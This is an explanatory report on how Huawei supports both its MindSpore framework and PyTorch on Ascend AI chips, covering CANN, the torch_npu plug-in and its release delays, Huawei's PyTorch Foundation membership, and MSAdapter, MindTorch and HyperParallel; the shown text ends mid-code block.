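# Huawei's support for both MindSpore and PyTorch on its Ascend chips

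## What MindSpore and PyTorch do on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs AI processors called Ascend. It also develops MindSpore, a software library for building and training neural networks. Most AI researchers, however, write their models in PyTorch, a rival library that Facebook (now Meta) released in 2016. Huawei continues to extend MindSpore while also maintaining the software that lets PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips. In 2023 it joined the PyTorch Foundation, the industry body that now hosts PyTorch.

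### From model code to chip

MindSpore and PyTorch are both deep-learning frameworks. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations on arrays of numbers, called tensors, with adjustable parameters that number in the billions in a large model. To train the network, a program runs example data through these operations, measures the error in the result, calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In the early 2000s, developers wrote much of this by hand, including the gradient calculations, according to the *White Paper on AI Framework Development* (2022) from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. With a framework, the developer describes the network in Python, and the software derives the gradients, manages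 memory and passes the arithmetic to a processor.

MindSpore and PyTorch pass arithmetic on as operators, which are elementary computations such as multiplying two matrices or adding two tensors element by element. Both frameworks reach Ascend chips through CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks), Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which Huawei engineers co-wrote, describes CANN from the bottom up: a driver that starts the device and schedules commands, a runtime that manages memory and execution, and libraries of ready-made code for individual operators. A separate component, the graph engine, optimizes whole networks. *MindVL* (2025), a paper on training image-and-text models on Ascend, matches CANN's parts to Nvidia's. For example, Huawei's HCCL moves data between chips, as Nvidia's NCCL does.

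The Ascend processor is a neural processing unit (NPU). It has a "cube" unit for matrix products and a vector unit for element-by-element work, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). *Ascend to Science* (2026) explains that CANN includes a compiler, Bisheng, that produces machine code for both units.

| Layer | PyTorch on Nvidia | PyTorch on Ascend | MindSpore on Ascend |
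|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch plus a Huawei plug-in | MindSpore |
| Chip maker's software | CUDA | CANN | CANN |
| Processor | Nvidia GPU | Ascend NPU | Ascend NPU |

A framework can hand operators to the chip singly or in bulk, and much of the difference between MindSpore and PyTorch began with that choice. Suppose x holds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and y holds 4, 5, 6, and a program contains two lines:

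```
z = x * y
w = z + 1
```

In eager mode, PyTorch's default, the multiplication goes to the chip as soon as Python reaches the first line. The result z, which is [4, 10, 18], is then in memory, where the programmer can print it. The addition runs as a separate job and gives [5, 11, 19]. In graph mode, a compiler reads both lines before anything runs and turns them into one program. If nothing else uses z, the compiler can fuse the two operators into one, which avoids writing z to memory and reading it back. MindSpore offers both modes and calls the eager one PyNative.

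*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe Team at Huawei, 2025) describes the drawbacks of each mode on Ascend. In eager mode, the CPU must send the NPU a message for every operator, and the NPU sits idle if it finishes one operator before the next message arrives. Graph mode removes that overhead but suits computations whose tensors keep the same shape from run to run. Huawei Cloud's service therefore uses both. It uses eager mode while a language model reads the user's prompt, because prompts vary in length and the operators require enough computation to keep the chip busy. It switches to graph mode while the model generates its answer, when the inputs are small and mostly uniform.

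### What MindSpore set out to do differently

Huawei published MindSpore's source code on 28 March 2020. The launch announcement, *MindSpore Officially Goes Open Source* (2020), promised easier development, a single framework for phones, local equipment and data centers, and joint optimization with Ascend processors. MindSpore would also run on GPUs and CPUs. Huawei slides from that August, *MindSpore And Cloud Native Ecosystem* (Huang and Liu, 2020), listed "native support for Ascend AI processor" among MindSpore's purposes. SiliconANGLE's *Huawei open-sources AI framework MindSpore to rival Google's TensorFlow* (2020) presented it as an alternative to PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, and named Imperial College London, Peking University and the University of Edinburgh among Huawei's partners in the work.

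The emphasis has since moved toward very large machines. *昇思MindSpore AI框架下载量超1300万* (Cui, 2025), a Chinese newspaper report, covered a December 2025 MindSpore summit whose theme translates as "an AI framework born for supernodes". A supernode is a group of chips with links fast enough that software can treat them as one computer. Huawei's CloudMatrix384, for example, joins 384 chips.

MindSpore's most distinctive early choice was how to compute gradients. In the example above, the gradient of w with respect to x is y, because moving x by a small amount moves w by y times as much. To find this, PyTorch's eager mode records the multiplication as it happens, saves the inputs, and then works backward through the record, applying the derivative rule for each operator. MindSpore's documentation calls this technique operator overloading. MindSpore's graph mode uses source transformation instead.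 It parses the Python source, converts it into an internal representation called MindIR, and derives the gradient program from that representation at compile time. The MindSpore 1.0 README presented this as a way to avoid a trade-off between early TensorFlow's static graphs, which were fast but awkward to build and debug, and PyTorch's dynamic graphs, which were convenient but hard to optimize fully.

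If a model contains an "if" statement, the record PyTorch makes in eager mode contains only the branch taken in that run. MindIR represents each branch as a function and the "if" as a selection between those functions, so the compiler can differentiate the whole structure (Huawei's slides for the CAPP Workshop, 2022).

In graph mode, MindSpore's compiler must interpret the source code, and it cannot interpret much of what Python permits. MindSpore's *Introduction to Graph Mode Programming*, from the version 2.9 manual, lists at length what works and what does not. Python's complex numbers do not work, for example, and under the basic rules, appending to a list creates a new list instead of changing the old one. A more permissive setting, now the default, accepts much more of the language, partly by passing unsupported code back to the ordinary Python interpreter. MindSpore's *Combination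 of Dynamic and Static Graphs* warns that this fallback can slow execution and prevents exporting the compiled model as MindIR. These limits are irritating for researchers who change their models often.

Compiling the whole network had a particular advantage on Ascend because, according to the design overview for MindSpore, the chip contains control processors as well as arithmetic units. The CPU can therefore send the chip an entire graph and wait for the final result, a technique the developers call sinking. It can even send several training steps at once. By contrast, PyTorch's default mode involves the CPU at every operator.

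PyTorch started with eager execution and MindSpore with compilation, but the two have become more alike since 2020. PyTorch now has compilers. *AutoParallel* (2026) describes how PyTorch's TorchDynamo and AOTAutograd capture a model's computation and derive the backward pass to form a single graph, which a third component compiles into fused operators. MindSpore's PyNative mode computes gradients from a record of operations, much as PyTorch does, and its graph mode can now build a graph by tracing operator calls as well as by parsing source code.

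MindSpore also bet heavily on automatic parallelism. A big model does not fit on one chip, so someone has to decide how to split every tensor and when the chips should exchange data. For example, suppose two chips compute (X × W) × V. If each chip holds half the rows of X and a full copy of W, each computes half the rows of X × W. If V is then split between the chips, each chip needs all of X × W, so the halves must be gathered first. In manual parallelism, the engineer writes this exchange. MindSpore inserts it automatically once the user has specified how to split each operator, as MindSpore's *Distributed Parallel Native* describes, and also generates the matching communication for the backward pass.

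A fully automatic mode also chooses the splits. The user writes the model as if for one chip, and a search algorithm estimates the computing and communication time of different layouts that fit in memory. One available algorithm finds the best layout under its cost model, but its search grows exponentially with the number of chips and operators. MindSpore's developers say that another, SAPP, produces optimal layouts almost instantly even for huge networks. These layouts are optimal only according to an estimate, so errors in the estimate can lead to a worse layout.

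PyTorch users have more often chosen and configured a parallelism scheme themselves. A common choice is fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which saves memory by splitting a model's parameters, gradients and optimizer state across chips. MindSpore's lead in this area has also narrowed. *AutoParallel*, from November 2026, replaces FSDP's fixed splitting rule with a search over placements for each operator, and its output runs through PyTorch's existing compiler.

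### Why Huawei wants its own framework and still needs PyTorch

Huawei announced a training and inference framework in 2018, as part of a plan to supply every layer from chip to application. The American restrictions usually given as the reason for MindSpore came later and made that plan more valuable to Huawei. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before selling the company American technology. Later rules cut Huawei off from the leading contract chipmakers and, from October 2022, restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced AI processors to China.

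US export rules generally don't restrict published open-source software, so Huawei can download PyTorch's code like anyone else. But it cannot decide on its own when PyTorch changes, which processors the maintainers test, or whether a feature that suits Ascend goes into the shared code. Huawei can make these decisions for MindSpore.

Chinese policy circles have also treated frameworks as a matter of national interest. CAICT called them "the operating systems for the intelligent economy era" and described AI as important to the country's influence in science and technology. The comparison is pointed in China, where foreign products also long dominated the operating system market. CAICT said that two foreign frameworks, TensorFlow and PyTorch, had split the field between them by 2019, and it presented MindSpore as one of several newer efforts, alongside frameworks from the Chinese companies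 Baidu and Megvii.

*MindVL* makes an engineering case for a dedicated Ascend framework that fits CANN closely. It argues that frameworks written around CUDA cannot use Ascend hardware directly, and that simple adaptation is costly and loses performance. This establishes a need for Ascend-specific software, but some of that software could sit underneath PyTorch. Even *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, which has Huawei co-authors, credits MindSpore's tight integration only with "potentially superior performance".

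However, a great deal of work already exists in PyTorch. Tech.eu's *Pytorch* (July 2026) reports that the vast majority of organisations training frontier AI models use it. JetBrains' *PyTorch vs. TensorFlow* (May 2026) reports that 85% of deep-learning papers at top AI conferences use PyTorch. It also counts more than 220,000 PyTorch-compatible models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, against around 15,000 for TensorFlow. The same guide puts TensorFlow ahead in overall "market share", 37% to 25%, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The research and model figures matter more for Huawei because customers who want to run or adapt the newest large models will usually find them in PyTorch first.

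A laboratory that moves to Ascend therefore brings PyTorch code and engineers who know PyTorch. If they had to rewrite everything in MindSpore, they would be changing frameworks as well as chips. Mark Collier, the PyTorch Foundation's executive director, told TFiR that nobody would think of shipping a new chip without testing it fully on PyTorch, and he made much the same point in The Stack's *There's growing pressure on the PyTorch Foundation*. Collier has an obvious interest in saying so, but the history of other frameworks supports his claim. Microsoft's backing did not keep its own framework, CNTK, going. According to CAICT, Microsoft stopped active development in 2019 and some of the team switched to supporting PyTorch. The developers of Chainer, an early framework, moved their work to PyTorch the same year.

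PyTorch also changes often. Simpson (2026), in *Building the Open Intelligence Layer*, a PyTorch Foundation update of 4 December, reports three releases in the third quarter, ending with version 2.15, and another due before the end of the year. The project has revised its installation site to make it easier to find "out-of-tree" back ends, which support hardware through code kept outside PyTorch's own. Anyone who maintains such a back end, or tries to imitate PyTorch's interface in another framework, has to keep up with these releases.

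Huawei has done both, so PyTorch code can run on an Ascend chip in two ways. With Huawei's plug-in, torch_npu, PyTorch itself runs the program without MindSpore. For the line z = x * y, the plug-in maps PyTorch's multiplication operator onto the corresponding code in CANN. With a translation layer such as MSAdapter, the developer still writes the line in PyTorch's style, but the layer turns it into a MindSpore operation, and MindSpore passes the work to CANN.

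## How PyTorch runs on Ascend: torch_npu and Huawei's PyTorch Foundation seat

A short PyTorch program can look almost the same on an Ascend chip as on an Nvidia one. The program below creates a tensor with one row and two columns, fills it with ones, and places it on the NPU:

```
import torch
print(torch.ones(1, 2, device='npu'))
```

The code that operates the chip comes from torch_npu, a separate package that Huawei publishes under the Ascend name. The user installs CANN, then the ordinary CPU version of PyTorch, then torch_npu.

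### From one line of Python to the chip

Python has to load the plug-in before PyTorch can recognise "npu". A Python package can list names called "entry points" in its installation files for other packages to look up. PyTorch's blog post *Challenges and Efforts in PyTorch Multi-Device Integration* describes how torch_npu lists a loading function under the name `torch.backends`. When a program runs `import torch`, PyTorch looks up that name and runs the function. The plug-in then registers its code for each operator it supports.

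`torch.ones`, which creates a tensor filled with ones, has several implementations, and a PyTorch component called the dispatcher chooses among them. The dispatcher works like a table, with operators down the side and "dispatch keys" across the top. A key can stand for a type of device, such as a CPU or an Nvidia GPU. When an operator takes tensors as input, the dispatcher reads the device from them. `torch.ones` has no input tensors, so the dispatcher uses the `device` argument instead.

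PyTorch stores the active keys as single bits in one number, which limits it to about 64 keys, too few for every chip maker to have its own. It therefore reserves a key called PrivateUse1 for devices whose code is kept outside PyTorch, and torch_npu uses that key under the name "npu". The dispatcher finds the entry for `torch.ones` under PrivateUse1 and calls Huawei's code.

That code is in OpPlugin, the operator library inside torch_npu. It reserves memory on the chip and calls CANN, which runs the fill operation on the NPU. To print the result, PyTorch copies the two numbers back to the CPU. The README for Ascend's *TorchNPU* has a similar example that multiplies two small matrices. The printed result is labeled `device='npu:0'`, meaning the first NPU in the machine.

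Gradients go through the same dispatcher, which has separate keys for automatic differentiation. The backward pass for z = x * y uses ordinary multiplication, so the dispatcher sends that to OpPlugin too. PyTorch already has the derivative rule, so Huawei only has to supply the multiplication.

PyTorch's developers originally kept PrivateUse1 as a fallback for when other keys ran out. They needed more than 100 pull requests (proposed code changes) to make it work properly with gradients, distributed training, mixed-precision arithmetic, saved checkpoints and other parts of PyTorch.

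When training spans several chips, PyTorch's distributed library uses a communication back end to transfer data between them. The torch_npu plug-in supplies one built on HCCL, Huawei's collective communication library, with operations such as AllReduce, which adds up arrays held on different chips and gives every chip the total. The plug-in also supports FSDP2, the newer version of PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel.

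`torch.compile`, PyTorch's route to graph mode, requires more work from Huawei because a back end has to turn the sequence of operators PyTorch captures into an efficient program for Ascend. Huawei engineer Peng Xue presented one such back end, Torchair, at a Hangzhou meetup in May 2025, according to PyTorch (2025). It has one mode for reducing launch overhead and another for more extensive tuning. TorchNPU's developers also work on Inductor, PyTorch's standard compiler back end, and on NPUGraph, which offloads execution of a captured graph to the chip. MFusion, a MindSpore component, can also operate inside `torch.compile`.

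Huawei is also trying to speed up programs that don't use the compiler. Version 26.1.0 of the plug-in can fuse operators in eager mode without first building a graph, according to the product page for Ascend's *TorchNPU*. This reduces CPU overhead.

### From a patched PyTorch to a plug-in

Huawei first supported PyTorch on Ascend by patching the source code of PyTorch 1.5.0, so users ran Huawei's altered copy. Patching let Huawei change whatever Ascend needed, but a patch written for one version of PyTorch may not fit the next. Huawei introduced the torch_npu plug-in with its release for PyTorch 1.8.1. TorchNPU's *Support Description* dates Huawei's 1.5.0 release to July 2021 and its 1.8.1 release to April 2022.

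Huawei's developers also sought dedicated dispatch keys for Ascend in PyTorch. In a forum post, *Registering a new 'NPU' device type to PyTorch*, they asked for review of a pull request that would have added the keys, and called the registration "very important" for their extension. The extension now uses PrivateUse1 instead, a dispatch key available to any outside device.

That slot became a practical option with PyTorch 2.1, in 2023. Since then, according to PyTorch's *Accelerator Integration* (2025), the community has improved PrivateUse1 and added extension points in PyTorch's core modules. In a developer forum thread, *Any simple example about the new way to register custom device*, one programmer called torch_npu a good example of this way of registering a device but "too complicated" to learn from.

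torch_npu has loaded automatically since version 2.5.1. Before that, a program needed the line `import torch_npu`, so code written for Nvidia chips had to be edited even if nothing else needed to change. Ascend still recommends including the line to make sure the device initialises.

In 2026 Huawei changed the project's name and organisation. It had called the software both Ascend Extension for PyTorch and torch_npu. It announced new naming rules on 30 June, and by 4 August its documentation used the single name TorchNPU (Ascend, 2026). The installable package is still called `torch-npu`. A technical committee now sets the project's direction and reviews releases, while special interest groups look after the core plug-in, distributed training, graph mode and usability. The committee belongs to Huawei's Ascend for PyTorch community and has no authority over PyTorch itself.

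### What it costs to stay outside upstream

A plug-in lets Huawei add support for a new Ascend chip without waiting for PyTorch's maintainers to review the code. PyTorch's documentation presents this independence as a major benefit of the approach. However, Huawei has to adapt the plug-in to each PyTorch release after it comes out.

The 2026 release dates show how long this takes. The torch_npu dates below come from the package history in Ascend's *torch-npu 2.14.0* (2026).

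| Version | PyTorch release | First torch_npu test version | Final torch_npu release | Delay to final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.12 | 13 May 2026 | 14 May 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 75 days |
| 2.13 | 8 July 2026 (planned date) | 12 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 99 days |
| 2.14 | 2 September 2026 | None listed | 15 October 2026 | 43 days |

The dates for PyTorch 2.12 and 2.14 come from release announcements by the PyTorch Foundation and PyTorch (2026), and the date for 2.13 comes from the PyTorch release schedule. Three versions are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that getting the plug-in to run takes less time than finishing it. A test version for 2.12 came out one day after PyTorch's own release, and finishing the plug-in took another ten weeks.

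Users can't get around the delay by installing a newer PyTorch, because each plug-in version requires the matching PyTorch version. torch_npu 2.14.0 accepts only PyTorch 2.14.0. The restriction can also surprise people who install other software on top. In the forum thread *How to deploy vllm-ascend in AutoDL's 910B instance?*, one reply suggested installing vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and then its Ascend add-on, but warned that the add-on would downgrade PyTorch to 2.5.1.

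MindSpeed LLM, Huawei's library for training language models on Ascend, lags much further behind. Version 26.0.0, from April 2026, is paired with PyTorch 2.7.1, which was then about ten months old. Huawei had released torch_npu for PyTorch 2.9 in January and added 2.10 on 30 April, so a missing plug-in does not explain the lag. MindSpeed LLM's *Release Notes* (2026) give no reason, but they list the same PyTorch version for the two previous releases and the version still in development. They also list the same version of Megatron, the Nvidia training library on which MindSpeed builds, for all four versions.

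The most likely explanation is that Huawei chose PyTorch 2.7.1 as a stable base for large training jobs. Its support schedule fits this explanation, since 2.7.1 was still in active development after the newer 2.8.0 had moved to maintenance, although both had the same release date. A company in the middle of a long training run may prefer an old version that works, but a researcher who wants a feature from PyTorch 2.12 will not find it in this combination.

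Supporting old PyTorch versions creates extra work. On 15 October 2026, Huawei released seven torch_npu packages, for PyTorch versions from 2.7.1 to 2.14. The developer zjucn reported running the tests on five PyTorch versions for one small fix to functions that save checkpoints. Huawei has begun to reduce this work by building the plug-in for several PyTorch versions from one set of source files.

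Small differences in behaviour can also last for years. One involved `reduce_scatter`, an operation that adds up data from several chips and gives each chip one part of the result. PyTorch 2.2 required the input to contain exactly one tensor per chip, each as large as the output. PyTorch dropped these rules in version 2.3, but torch_npu kept enforcing them. A call that worked on Nvidia chips could therefore fail on Ascend, even under PyTorch 2.7.1. Ascend developers merged a fix in 2026.

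Most of PyTorch's own tests target CPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so they did not protect Huawei against such gaps. Ascend developers maintain patches that adapt those tests to the NPU. Until recently, PyTorch had no standard way to warn developers of outside back ends that a proposed change might break their software. These developers had to keep checking for changes themselves, and any failures they found stayed on their own dashboards, where PyTorch's reviewers could not see them.

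PyTorch's *Introducing Cross-Repository CI Relay* describes a remedy, a relay that notifies registered projects of each proposed change so that they can test it on their own hardware. Projects at the lowest of four levels only receive the notice, and those at the next level can also send results to a PyTorch dashboard. The top level would let a failed test block the change, but PyTorch has reserved the upper two levels for later. A change that breaks Ascend can therefore still enter PyTorch, though reviewers have a better chance of seeing the problem first. The Ascend code repository already has a test workflow that responds to upstream events, and its developers have added logging to troubleshoot it.

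### "Upstream first", at Cambricon and at Huawei

Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that competes with Huawei, advertises a policy of "upstream first", meaning that it submits changes to PyTorch's shared code instead of keeping them in a private branch. According to Xinzhiyuan's news article *刚刚，寒武纪拿下PyTorch最高席位，与英伟达同桌* (2026), public review can take months for a single patch, while a private branch works immediately but needs repair every time PyTorch changes. The article also credits Cambricon with contributions to seven parts of PyTorch, including `torch.compile`, distributed computing and the profiler.

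Cambricon and Huawei work in much the same way. Both keep the code for their own chips outside PyTorch and try to make the shared code work better with any chip. Cambricon's plug-in, Torch-MLU, also uses PrivateUse1, and Huawei has used the phrase "upstream first" since at least 2023.

Huawei's upstream work has concentrated on that shared code. At the Hangzhou meetup, Huawei developer Zesheng Zong described a PyTorch community effort to make outside accelerators easier to support. It included automatic loading, improvements to PrivateUse1, daily plug-in tests, and OpenReg, a simulated device that lets PyTorch test its extension interface on an ordinary CPU. Minutes of the effort's working group, the Accelerator Integration WG, record Zong organising its roadmap. In the June 2025 talk description for *PyTorch in Production*, Li (2025) also credited Huawei with proposing and implementing features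 for mixed hardware and quality standards for accelerators.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves or from friendly coverage. A list of seven modules shows how widely Cambricon has contributed but not how much code PyTorch accepted, and Huawei's talk descriptions have the same limitation, so the evidence doesn't support ranking the two companies. It does show that Huawei pays for work that helps its competitors, since an improvement to PrivateUse1 is as useful to Cambricon's plug-in as to torch_npu.

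### The foundation seat

Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation as a premier member, then the top tier, on 17 October 2023. Zhang Dixuan, president of Huawei's Ascend computing business, predicted in the announcement (PyTorch Foundation, 2023) that the move would benefit Huawei, PyTorch and AI more widely. According to the announcement, Huawei would continue to optimise PyTorch to make full use of Ascend's computing power. The announcement linked this to a strategy of open hardware and software and did not mention MindSpore.

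Membership gave Huawei a seat on the foundation's governing board, which went to Fred Li, head of the company's computing open-source development team. According to an earlier version of the PyTorch Foundation membership page, premier members also had a guaranteed vote on the Technical Advisory Council and could connect their own hardware to PyTorch's testing infrastructure. Premier membership cost $150,000 a year plus a basic Linux Foundation membership. By May 2025, Yikun Jiang of Huawei was speaking publicly as a member of the technical council.

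The PyTorch Foundation renamed its "Premier" membership tier "Platinum" when it amended its charter in October 2025, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement*, which misspells the old name as "Primer". Platinum members still get one seat on the board and one on the technical council. The annual fee is $350,000, according to the foundation's current price list.

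These seats do not let Huawei vote Ascend code into PyTorch. The charter gives the board control of the budget and trademarks, along with general oversight, but excludes it from technical management of PyTorch. The one notable exception is that four-fifths of the board can remove or replace PyTorch's lead maintainer. The technical council coordinates the foundation's projects and recommends where to spend resources. Huawei's engineers therefore have to persuade the maintainers to accept Ascend code, which they could do without a membership. Xinzhiyuan's article overstated the board's power when it described the board as the body that decides which hardware PyTorch supports next and which features enter its main code.

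Huawei's seat lets it give its views on budgets and priorities, including how much money goes to testing on hardware other than Nvidia's. More companies now share that position. Alibaba Cloud's Platinum membership became public in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud joins PyTorch Foundation as Platinum member*). On 8 September, at a conference in Shanghai, the foundation presented Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon as new Platinum members and Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate, as a Gold member. Nebius, Nscale and Shopify joined at the Platinum level in October, according to the PyTorch Foundation.

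The Shanghai event was the first PyTorch Conference China, held together with several cloud-computing conferences. Liang Zhang, a vice president in Huawei's Ascend business, gave a keynote on Ascend and PyTorch, and a Cambricon engineer spoke about making PyTorch independent of any particular device. Alibaba Cloud, which also took part, handles upstream PyTorch differently, by maintaining its own distribution and keeping it close to the shared version, according to the PyTorch Foundation.

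In the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Fred Li said that since joining, Huawei had helped start the Accelerator Integration Working Group and Ascend had become "the first additional platform in PyTorch". Under PyTorch's *Additional Platforms Integration Guide*, an additional platform is one that appears on PyTorch's "Get Started" page after its maker meets requirements such as stable builds, documentation and a support channel. The listing makes Ascend easier to find but does not move its code into PyTorch.

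Li said Huawei was still working toward native support, which he defined as "native development, native release, native distribution". If Huawei achieved all three, Ascend users would no longer have to wait for a separate plug-in to catch up with PyTorch. The draft listing, *Installing on Ascend NPU*, still tells them to install CANN and then add torch-npu to PyTorch.

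## MindSpore's links to PyTorch: MSAdapter, HyperParallel and MFusion

MSAdapter lets MindSpore run code written in PyTorch's style. MindSpore's developers now also bring its techniques to people who stay with PyTorch, through HyperParallel, a library for training on many chips, and MFusion, a tool that merges operators.

### PyTorch code on MindSpore

MindSpore's developers built MSAdapter with Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. MindSpore's *MSAdapter, an Adaptation Tool for Efficiently Porting PyTorch Code* says they did so because PyTorch dominated the field and Chinese frameworks had started too late to build a comparable body of users and code.

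The program below uses MSAdapter to pass two numbers through a linear layer:

```
import msadapter.pytorch as torch
import msadapter.pytorch.nn as nn

layer = nn.Linear(2, 1)
y = layer(torch.tensor([[1.0, 2.0]]))
```

In PyTorch, the first two lines would be `import torch` and `import torch.nn as nn`, and the rest would be the same. The layer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and then adds a bias. If the weights are 3 and 4 and the bias is 5, the result is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 5 = 16.

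The developers later renamed MSAdapter to MindTorch, and the MindTorch contributor guide shows the code inside the linear layer. The code converts the input to a MindSpore tensor, runs the linear operation, and converts the result back to a tensor with PyTorch-style methods. MindSpore passes the arithmetic to CANN, so the operation doesn't use PyTorch's dispatcher or torch_npu.

Training took more editing. MindSpore's article compares PyTorch and MSAdapter versions of a program that trains AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The data processing and model are identical apart from the imports, but the training loops differ. In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` calculates the gradients and `optimizer.step()` adjusts the parameters. The MSAdapter version wraps the model, loss function and optimizer in MindSpore objects, and a single call performs the forward pass, the backward pass and the update.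 MindSpore's gradient tools start from a function, while PyTorch's start from a computed result, which is probably why early MSAdapter users had to rewrite the loop.

Later versions need fewer changes. The user imports a module called `mstorch_enable` at the top of the program, and any later `import torch` loads MindTorch's module instead of PyTorch's. The code is hosted on OpenI, a Chinese open-source platform. The project's README, *MSAdapter*, had an example with an ordinary PyTorch training loop, including `loss.backward()`, but still listed PyTorch's automatic-differentiation and distributed-training interfaces as work in progress.

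### From MSAdapter to MindTorch, and back again

MindTorch's version table pairs each release with a version of MindSpore:

| Version | Release date | Matching MindSpore version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 June 2023 | 2.0.0 |
| 0.2.1 | 1 February 2024 | 2.2.1 or 2.2.10 |
| 0.3 | 29 April 2024 | 2.3.0-rc1 |
| 0.4 | 31 October 2024 | 2.4.0 |

MSAdapter 0.1 covered more than 1,000 PyTorch interfaces, and its developers had checked more than 70 networks, according to OpenI's *MSAdapter 0.1 release*. A program can still fail to run if a single interface it needs is missing.

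The developers renamed the package from `msadapter` to `mindtorch` around the time of MindSpore 2.2.1. MSAdapter became the name of a wider project to bring code from PyTorch, JAX and other frameworks to MindSpore, with MindTorch as its PyTorch part. Judging by its name, OpenI's system image for version 0.3 also included torch_npu, so users could try both MindTorch and torch_npu on one machine.

In 2026 Huawei's tools use the name MSAdapter again, but its version numbers do not form a single series. One of these tools, msProbe, records values inside a running model to help engineers trace numerical errors. Its release notes list support for MSAdapter 2.1.0, while the installation guide for MindSpore's vLLM plug-in specifies MSAdapter 0.6.0.

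These are probably versions of the same project. In *Precision Data Collection in MSAdapter*, from the documentation for Huawei's MindStudio developer tools, msProbe's sample output gives the framework as "mindtorch" and the data type as a MindSpore tensor. *MindSpeed MindSpore介绍*, Ascend's 2026 guide to running Huawei's training library on MindSpore, has users download MSAdapter from the original OpenI repository. Huawei's documents do not explain the number 2.1.0, but it may refer to the version of PyTorch whose interface MSAdapter imitates, since 2.1.0 is also the oldest PyTorch version that msProbe supports.

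### Where the imitation breaks down

Some differences can change a result. In PyTorch, a slice of a tensor shares memory with the original, so a change to the slice also changes the original:

```
x = torch.tensor([-1.0, 5.0])
x[0:1].clamp_(min=0)
```

The second line replaces negative numbers in the slice with zero, which makes x equal to [0, 5] in PyTorch. MindTorch's adaptation guide, from the time of version 0.3, warns that such an operation has no effect on the original tensor. In MindTorch, x would therefore stay at [-1, 5] unless the programmer assigned the new value back to the slice. This mistake is harder to find than a missing interface if the program keeps running with the wrong number.

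The guide also told users to choose the processor through MindSpore's settings, because PyTorch's `.to()` did not select one. An earlier guide on OpenI advised deleting `.to()` calls, along with anything beginning with `torch.cuda`. Programmers had to rewrite any custom gradient rules in MindSpore's format. They could not save intermediate values from the forward pass, so the backward pass had to recompute them from the inputs.

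Extensions are a bigger obstacle, because research projects often depend on custom CUDA operators or on other libraries built on PyTorch. Under the guide's instructions, users port CUDA operators to MindSpore by hand and move the relevant parts of PyTorch-based libraries to MindTorch. The developers had begun to adapt some common libraries themselves, such as einops, which rearranges tensor dimensions.

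MSAdapter's early users also got only part of the benefit of MindSpore's compiler. According to the first README, MSAdapter supported training in eager mode but only some networks in graph mode, which uses the compiler. In-place operations, which overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one, did not work in graph mode, so users had to change PyTorch code that relied on them before compiling it. These operations still cause some trouble in 2026. According to MindStudio, msProbe may miss gradient data around them because of how MSAdapter computes gradients.

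Huawei now does much of the adaptation for large language models itself. Its MindSpeed-Core-MS scripts download training code written for PyTorch, including Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and patch it to run on MindSpore, according to Ascend. The setup also adds MSAdapter's folder to Python's package search path, so an unchanged `import torch` line can find MSAdapter.

Ascend's *MindSpore Backend* says users can switch to MindSpore "seamlessly" and lists support for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GLM-4.5. That is a reasonable description for someone training a supported model with supported features, but Ascend's *MindSpeed MindSpore后端介绍*, the feature list for MindSpeed 2.3.0, marks only four of nine memory-saving features and one of six multimodal features as available on MindSpore. Fully sharded data parallelism works, but not together with pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers on different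 chips.

### PyTorch-like interfaces, vLLM and SGLang

MindSpore's developers have also made MindSpore itself more like PyTorch. The `mindspore.mint` interfaces closely follow PyTorch's names and arguments, so PyTorch programmers can write familiar code without a translation layer. MindSpore 2.8 added a demonstration feature that picks an operator's implementation based on where its tensors are stored, much as PyTorch's dispatcher does. It also added `saved_tensors_hooks`, which has the same name as a PyTorch feature. These hooks let a program intercept the values saved for the backward pass, for example to move them out of the chip's memory until they are needed.

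For people who serve finished models, compatibility with the serving software can matter more than the framework's own interface. MindSpore 2.6 introduced a plug-in for the serving program vLLM. The user adds `import vllm_mindspore` at the top of a script and calls vLLM as usual. The plug-in needs MSAdapter, probably because vLLM relies on PyTorch.

MindSpore 2.8 updated the plug-in to vLLM 0.11.0 and added ACLGraph, a CANN feature that sends many operators to the chip at once. In a test with compressed versions of DeepSeek-V3 and R1, ACLGraph cut the average time to deliver operators from 30 to 10 milliseconds but raised total throughput by only about 5%.

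In November 2025 the developers of SGLang, another serving program, accepted code that lets it run models on MindSpore. SGLang still receives and schedules the requests, but a MindSpore model replaces its usual PyTorch one. PyTorch and MindSpore share tensors through DLPack, a standard that lets two libraries use the same data in memory without copying it. SGLang 0.5.6 could run DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Qwen3 this way. Unlike MSAdapter, this arrangement does not require MindSpore to imitate all of PyTorch, because the surrounding code can use PyTorch itself.

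### HyperParallel: one FSDP interface for two frameworks

HyperParallel began as a MindSpore project. *HyperParallel* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for supernodes and its implementation in MindSpore. The design manages data across different levels of memory, assigns different kinds of work to different chips, and lets users keep the instructions for splitting a model separate from the model's code. MindSpore 2.8 included a preview of HyperParallel.

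On 30 March 2026 the developers described a part that also works with PyTorch, in MindSpore's *HyPerParallel-FSDP实战揭秘，一套接口使能双框架FSDP* (2026). It provides fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) through a function called `fully_shard`, with the same name and arguments as PyTorch's own. An environment variable, a setting outside the program, selects the framework:

```
export HYPER_PARALLEL_PLATFORM="torch"
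```

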